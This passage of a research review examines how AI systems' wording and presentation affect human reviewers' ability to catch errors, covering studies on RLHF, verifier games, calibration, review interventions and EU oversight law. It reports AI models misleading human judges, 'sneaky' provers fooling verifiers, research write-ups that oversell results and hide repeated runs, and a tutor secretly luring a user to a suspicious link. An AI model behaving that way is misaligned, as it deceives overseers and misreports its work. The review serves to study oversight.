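The adjustment covers length, headings, lists and bold text but not hedges or boosters, so a model that won votes by dropping "may" and "possibly" would keep its advantage. It can also overcorrect, because some long answers win votes by being more complete. It changes only the ranking, so a company that trains directly on the votes still trains on users' taste in style.

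### Training on approval when nobody can check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model read a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models with a reward meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge output from before and after training. 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

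| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people's approval of their output rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Greater leniency can't fully explain these results. The model was right about half the time on the reading task, so someone who accepted every answer would be wrong about half the time. People's error rate was 58.5%, which means they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so their ability to tell the two apart must have fallen.

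People didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. But three minutes is far too short to read the whole story, so they had to rely on the argument they were given. These results don't isolate the effect of tone, because the arguments changed in content as well as wording, and the programs came with no justification.

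Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious challenge to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories to a small fraction of their length. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could rarely work out the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could judge an argument only by how good it sounded.

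Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text. In the programming task, the training had cut off the text of about a third of the problems.

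The critics did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two versions. According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because human judges in earlier work couldn't read the whole story either.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original title. People accepted more wrong answers from models trained to score well with a reward model that could not check their answers. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those misled people far less often. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training has the same effect, since a developer would normally give the reward model the document the questions are about. The result matters most for subjects where raters can't check the answer. For example, a rater with no medical training who compares two justifications for a drug dose is in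 much the same position as a reward model that has never seen the document.

### Training for answers that people can check

Rewarding only correct answers avoids the raters' biases, but it can make a model's justifications harder to review. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI on school mathematics and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. The model became very accurate, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

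The researchers then trained two kinds of model against each other. A small verifier model learned to predict whether a solution was correct, and a much larger prover model wrote solutions in one of two roles. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, and repeated the cycle.

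The training aimed to approach two properties from the theory of proofs. Completeness means that the helpful prover always produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trained to fool it. Ordinary approval training lacks soundness. If the verifier simply favoured confident-sounding solutions, the prover trained to fool it would soon produce wrong ones in the same style, and the verifier's next round of training would penalise it for accepting them.

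Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training had used only a small model as the judge. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those from the starting model, and more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

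Whether clearer justifications are worth a loss of accuracy depends on how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose an accurate but obscure system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 30% of its errors, so 7% of cases end in an undetected error. A clearer system that is wrong in 14% of cases leaves fewer undetected errors if reviewers catch more than half of its errors. This invented example leaves out the time reviewers spend and the right answers they reject. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off by letting a model work in any form and then write a separate proof for the reader.

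One unsuccessful variant of the training gave more weight to whether solutions were right or wrong, as the role required, and less to whether they convinced the verifier. The researchers suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. A human reviewer who learns that a system hedges when it is wrong could likewise rely on tone instead of looking for mistakes, which would stop working as soon as the system's style changed.

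The training method worked only when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, but not too small. It also needed problems with known answers, which exist for school mathematics but not for most decisions about hiring or child welfare. Over the rounds of training, people appeared to get worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although the researchers say that part of the study may be flawed.

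### How well models' wording matches their accuracy

In 2023, confidently worded answers from leading models were often wrong, but they were right more often than hedged ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Only 5% of answers to an ordinary prompt expressed any level of certainty. When prompts encouraged the models to explain their reasoning or state their certainty, confident wording was more common than hedging. Confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, where guessing would give 25%.

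The odds that an answer was right were about 2.4 times as high with a booster as with a hedge. But someone who trusted "I'm confident" would have accepted a wrong answer almost half the time.

Overconfident wording may also make later, accurate wording less useful to people. The same researchers had people play a 50-round quiz with an AI, with feedback after every round. When the AI's wording always matched its accuracy, people made the right choice in 97% of rounds. In another version, the AI gave five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 rounds. Its wording matched its accuracy in the remaining rounds, but people made the right choice in only 86% of them. When the AI instead hedged five right answers in the early rounds, people made the right choice in 98% of the remaining rounds.

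The researchers describe the early reliance on confident answers as excessive, because people relied on 81% of them when 66% were right. But players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one, so a player with no other information should have relied on every confident answer. The later loss is the more interesting result, but it needs repeating because each version had only 25 people, before the researchers excluded the lowest scorers as possible spammers.

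Many systems calculate a probability and then use a language model to put it into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this step. They gave each model 100 simulated predictions from a statistical system and asked it to describe the likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and to describe how certain the prediction was. The scenarios ranged from cancer and floods to restaurant recommendations.

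The models usually chose the same phrase when they were given the same prompt again, but their phrases did not match the numbers well, especially when describing certainty. Changing only the story could also change how well they did. Giving the models the exact summary figures made them less sensitive to the story, but their phrases still matched the numbers poorly, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words.

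Cerda-Mardini and colleagues use "miscalibrated" in an unusual sense. They counted how often a model contradicted its own ordering of phrases, for example by using "likely" for a lower probability than "unlikely", and penalised models that left phrases unused. They did not test whether "very likely" stood for a suitable range of probabilities, so a low score does not mean that a model overstated risks. They also did not measure how sure any model was of its own answers. Most of the models were small, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4, the only large commercial one in the experiment.

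A system like this could still mislead a reviewer even if its risk calculation were perfect. Two patients with the same risk might get differently worded justifications, and the reviewer could not tell that the difference came from the language model.

Developers say they want wording to match accuracy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says the models should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. Under OpenAI's ranking, unlike in the half-point example, confident wording helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. Whether training achieves these goals depends on whether the people or programs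 that score the answers can detect the errors.

#### Research write-ups that oversell their results

In a long report, a model can mislead in more ways than by choosing between "may" and "clearly". *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method. Their methods were compared with one that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower speed. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

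Both write-ups made the work look more successful than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a method has no effect, the best of ten such runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing, although the model's working notes described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both write-ups also gave long explanations of mechanisms that had very little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

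Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The problem was mainly that they left out facts the reader needed, which rewording would not have supplied. A hedge such as "these results may partly reflect chance" would have helped only by prompting someone to look for the repeated runs. The test can't show which part of training produced the overselling, or whether human ratings contributed. Newer models had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra did not say that it had based its method on the human invention, which it had apparently memorised, and the change Fable 5.1 presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. The researchers found these problems by examining the experiments and the models' working notes, which a reviewer given only the finished justification would not have.

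## Tests of ways to protect reviewers

Few reviewers have time to investigate a justification as thoroughly as Owen and Bye did, so researchers have tried quicker ways to help them. These include showing the evidence without the AI's conclusion, dividing up the work, prompting reviewers to think, warning them, and adding a second model as a check. Only the test of model reviewers varied the wording of a text. The other tests show whether people catch more errors, but not whether tone affects them less.

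### Showing evidence without a verdict

A reviewer who sees only source material can't be swayed by an AI's argument. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with online raters who checked whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers showed different parts of this output to groups of about 72 people each. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

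Search results and quotations alone helped most. When the AI's verdict was right, raters with this evidence judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If we count disagreement with the AI's verdict as an objection, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.85 to 1.18, while response bias (c) changed little, from 0.14 to 0.23. Neither group saw the verdict, so the improvement came from better fact-checking, not a change in deference.

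Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning did similar harm. Showing two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed raters, perhaps because they ignored both.

Withholding the verdict can therefore make reviewers less accurate when the AI is right. In those cases, raters who saw only the evidence misjudged about 21% of sentences, compared with 14% for those who also saw the reasoning and verdict. All the sentences in this comparison were difficult for the AI. With a system that is right 95% of the time, showing the verdict might raise overall accuracy even though reviewers would miss more of its errors.

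The benefit also disappeared with time. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences. The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced the odds of a correct rating by about 27%, enough to lower 75% accuracy to 69%. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, though less successful raters may also have dropped out. A company that tests its display on new reviewers could therefore choose one that hinders experienced reviewers.

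#### Making evidence easy to open

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence one click away on the same screen. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty score and two documents, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source of information.

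Participants in the newer experiment used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, which converts to a d′ of about 1.0. That is far better than the 0.15 for Kim and colleagues' participants with sources, but Kim's team chose unusually hard questions. All the newer participants had access to the documents, so we can't tell how much the documents helped.

The study shows that people can read a written justification instead of checking the evidence. Of those who saw only the verdict and certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also read an explanation, depending on its type. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they relied on wrong verdicts, so the explanations may have conveyed enough of the evidence to make up for the documents people skipped. Skipping documents would be more dangerous if the explanation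 were misleading.

Access to evidence didn't stop people from responding to stated certainty either. They used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty scores and 46.5% of those with low ones, even though Warren and colleagues had balanced the scores so that verdicts with high scores were no more likely to be right. The study used only eight claims, so differences between them may explain some of this gap. The documents also carried no source names, and some participants took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. Presentation can therefore influence how people judge evidence as well as arguments.

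The question a reviewer answers may matter as much as the display. In early trials, the researchers asked a few people whether each claim was true. The participants concentrated on the documents and often paid little attention to the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI, so they instead asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict, and added a time limit. An organisation that wants independent review might prefer the original question.

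### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Reviewers could check more thoroughly if they had fewer cases. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide alone when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. Several raters judged each of these sentences with evidence to help them, and the majority vote decided. The combined system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Each rating took about four minutes, so five or six raters together spent 20 to 25 minutes on a sentence.

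The AI's confidence also determined which errors went unchecked. Calculated from the published percentages, its errors numbered about 236, of which about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. No person checked the other 125 or so, more than half the total. These errors are most like a confidently worded wrong recommendation because the AI had high confidence in them.

The method depends on the AI's confidence predicting its accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on 952 harder and more varied questions, and it improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. For some questions, people had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. On these, the confidence of the model doing the checking, GPT-5-mini, was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong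 ones, so sending people only the cases it was unsure about would be little better than choosing cases at random.

### Splitting the task

A long justification can lead a reader to miss a weak step. Splitting the question into smaller ones might prevent this by making the reviewer consider each step separately. Xu and colleagues compared this approach with showing people the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. They used 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure. In the split version, the model broke each question into about nine parts and answered them all. It gave a person the parts where its confidence was below 80%, then combined all the answers into a final one.

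| Help | Correct when AI was right (46 questions) | Correct when AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| AI's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers produced a clear gain where the AI was right (17.4 points) and no reliable gain where it was wrong (5.3 points). Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but people did no worse with the AI's wrong answers than alone, and any source of answers will help most when it is right. The two gains also don't differ reliably (p is about 0.09, calculated from the published intervals). Better evidence of overreliance is that people adopted one of the AI's suggestions in 61% of cases where its main answer was wrong, although some would have made the same mistake unaided.

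Splitting the question didn't produce this imbalance, but it didn't produce a gain either. The researchers suggest that splitting is less risky because people don't see the model's answers, but they also describe a screen that showed the AI's proposed answer to each part. People supplied answers to only about a fifth of the parts, and the model wrote the final answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a person would review a recommendation in pieces.

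The largest gain over unassisted people was on questions about long stories, where accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model answered almost every part of those questions itself. On factual questions with several independent steps, where people supplied about half of the answers, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. The method got every deception case in the test wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a suspicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, none of which concerned the tutor's behaviour.

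The procedure itself created this omission error. Whoever writes the smaller questions decides what the reviewer considers, and here the model whose judgment needed checking wrote them. Xu and colleagues propose instructing the model to write questions about the assistant's conduct. People could also write a fixed checklist in advance, which would keep the AI from choosing what to leave out.

### Making people think first

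If reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice, its tone can't influence that first judgment. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested interventions of this kind in 2021 under the name "cognitive forcing". According to later accounts of the experiment, these interventions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones and found them cumbersome. Reviewers can also still abandon their first answer. The physicians in the CORA experiment wrote down their own answers first and gave up 17 of 48 correct ones when CORA was wrong.

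Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that reviewers see after the AI's work instead of before it. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. In three of the tasks, the plan had a planted error that carried through to the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, then responded to a prompt. One group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked to continue.

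People given the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work least often, and people given the what-if prompt accepted it most often, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008). But neither group differed reliably from the control group, which had no prompt, so the result does not establish that the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt.

In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the assumptions prompt seemed to have the opposite effect, reducing the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those of the control group. But in this analysis people were also more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, while in the raw figures they were less accurate on them. The adjusted analysis may have counted inaccurate feedback as the outcome by mistake, in which case the prompt more than halved the odds of getting a task wrong. The two analyses can't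 both be right as published, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against the prompt.

The prompts did not measurably increase people's workload, which is encouraging if their benefit turns out to be real. Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful even though it performed worst, so organisations shouldn't choose prompts by asking reviewers which they prefer.

Searching for assumptions could plausibly counter the effect of tone in particular. In Park and colleagues' experiment, confident wording had its largest effect on missing steps, and a reviewer who has to state what a step assumes may notice what is missing. This remains a guess until an experiment varies both the prompt and the tone.

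### Warning people about errors

A warning about AI error is easy to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of fictional tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. They saw an AI recommendation with each of 60 images. The recommendation was wrong for ten images, all with the same 60–40 mixture of colours, and participants could see the right answer by looking carefully at the image. They then classified 25 more images with the AI switched off.

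The table shows how often people misclassified images that had the mixture the AI got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of its two versions.

| Experiment | Information given | Errors with AI advice | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
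| | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | None | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. The first experiment only partly supports this. People who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who were given no rate in the second half of the AI-assisted task, but they did not differ reliably from those who read that 80% were correct.

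The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but made little difference in the third while the AI was giving advice. Chance could explain why the two results differ. A rough pooled estimate from the published averages and spreads suggests that the warning prevented errors on about 9% of these images, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 16%. The warning still left most of the problem in place. In the third experiment, people with a warning and AI advice made eight times as many errors on these images as people with no advice.

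In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, people who had read the warning no longer differed reliably from those who had never received advice, while the unwarned group still did. The researchers conclude that the warning reduced the lasting influence of the AI's mistakes. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly when compared directly, so this conclusion depends mainly on the second experiment.

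In the first experiment, informed participants made no more errors than others on images where the AI was right. Warnings may do more harm in harder tasks, where people can't tell for themselves when the advice is good. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

Warnings also seem to offer little protection against a persuasive display. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them and that its verdict could be wrong. Raters who saw the verdict with the reasoning still made errors by following it. A general warning doesn't identify which recommendations are doubtful.

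### Adding a model as a second reviewer

A language model can read every justification without getting tired, and in the fact-checking experiment the AI was more accurate overall than a typical rater. But models are sensitive to tone too. In *Style over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, half accepted and half rejected. Another model, Claude Opus 5, had written a confident and a hedged version of each paper, with instructions to keep the scientific content and length the same.

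All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. The ratio ranged from 1.3:1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7:1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a fixed threshold for acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version.

Some changes of this kind are noise, because a model can give the same paper different scores on different occasions. The researchers also rewrote the papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers of English, without adding grammatical mistakes. This made no significant difference to any model's preferences in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 7.5% of papers only in the native version and 8.5% only in the non-native version. These figures roughly show how often decisions change without a consistent preference, and the 21.0% is well above both.

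The preference came mostly from lower scores for hedged papers. These contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals. All six models scored them significantly lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident papers, all three models they tested gave lower scores. When they removed boosters, only one model gave significantly lower scores. The reward model that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined similarly scored plain replies far above hedged ones.

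The models gave higher scores to the confident versions of both accepted and rejected papers, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no reliable preference on the rejected ones. This looks more like general leniency towards confident text than an ability to tell good research from bad. Still, a reviewer might reasonably give a paper a lower score for hedging its main result, since it then claims less. The experiment had no planted errors, so it doesn't show how many mistakes a model would miss because of confident wording.

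Suppose a person and a model both review each recommendation, and either can block it. Each misses 40% of errors with neutral wording and 50% with confident wording. If they miss errors independently, 16% get past both with neutral wording and 25% with confident wording. The second reviewer catches many of the errors the first misses, but confident wording now increases the number that get through by more than half, compared with a quarter for one reviewer. If the person and the model tend to miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches fewer of them.

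An organisation could limit this problem by giving the model the recommendation and the underlying records without the justification. The organisation would still need people for some purposes. Jain and colleagues argue that a capable AI rater might sabotage its ratings, and that an AI can't be relied on to know what people want in entirely new situations.

### Rewriting justifications in neutral wording

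The most direct way to address tone would be to have a program rewrite each justification in neutral wording before the reviewer reads it. None of the experiments described here compares how many errors reviewers catch with original and rewritten justifications. The tone experiments make the idea plausible, since Park and colleagues' participants reported more errors with neutral than confident wording, but they don't show that an automatic rewrite would work on a real system's output.

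The conference-paper experiment suggests that such a program could be built but might alter the meaning of the text. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave their rewriting model detailed rules for preserving content and measured how well it followed them. On a scale of factual consistency where 1 is best, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the lower score only to 0.935, so some of the difference may come from other changes to the text. A slight change of meaning that may do little harm in a conference paper could matter a lot in a justification for a drug dose.

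Neutral wording is also hard to define. A program that changed "may indicate" to "indicates" would make a doubtful recommendation sound more certain. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied on plainly worded answers about as often as on confident ones. Removing boosters but keeping hedges would avoid adding certainty, as long as the hedges reflected real doubt.

Whether rewriting is worthwhile depends on how informative the original tone is. In the earlier example about checking time, removing an informative tone would add 240 minutes of work per 100 recommendations, because the reviewer's best remaining policy is to check everything. Removing an uninformative tone would save 140 minutes, because the reviewer would stop relying on it. The developer could find out which case applies by comparing the system's wording with its accuracy on past recommendations.

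### Legal duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. As Vicente and Matute summarise Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their strengths and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and override or reverse it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on AI. The law therefore treats this tendency, known as automation bias, as partly a design problem.

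These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The new date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products such as medical devices, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope.

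Awareness of automation bias may not change much by itself. In the third warning experiment, people who had noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but the groups with advice still followed about a third of its wrong recommendations. The pilots who shut down a sound engine also knew that one alert was not enough. A company could accurately inform reviewers about a system's weaknesses, and they could still miss most of its errors. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills an overseer needs.

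Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can give false assurance. If people can't catch a system's errors, their presence makes the system look safer than it is, and the developers, companies and agencies responsible for it may face less accountability for the harm it does. In Anthropic's coding study, for example, a person had to approve every command. That rule would suggest that dangerous commands were usually stopped, but 86% of testers approved one.

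Other evidence counts against a sweeping version of this argument. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, and in Colorado, children had fewer injury-related hospital admissions when the teams reviewing their cases could see a score. Those workers had their own information to compare with the AI's output. Human oversight can work under such conditions, so requiring independent access to the evidence would offer more protection than requiring only a person's approval. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whom Vicente and Matute cite, similarly argues that laws requiring oversight should also set out the conditions and procedures that make it effective.

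A law could also require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. An agency could plant 100 known errors among its ordinary cases, remove them before they took effect, and estimate the share its reviewers catch to within about 10 percentage points. It would also need to count how often reviewers rejected sound recommendations.
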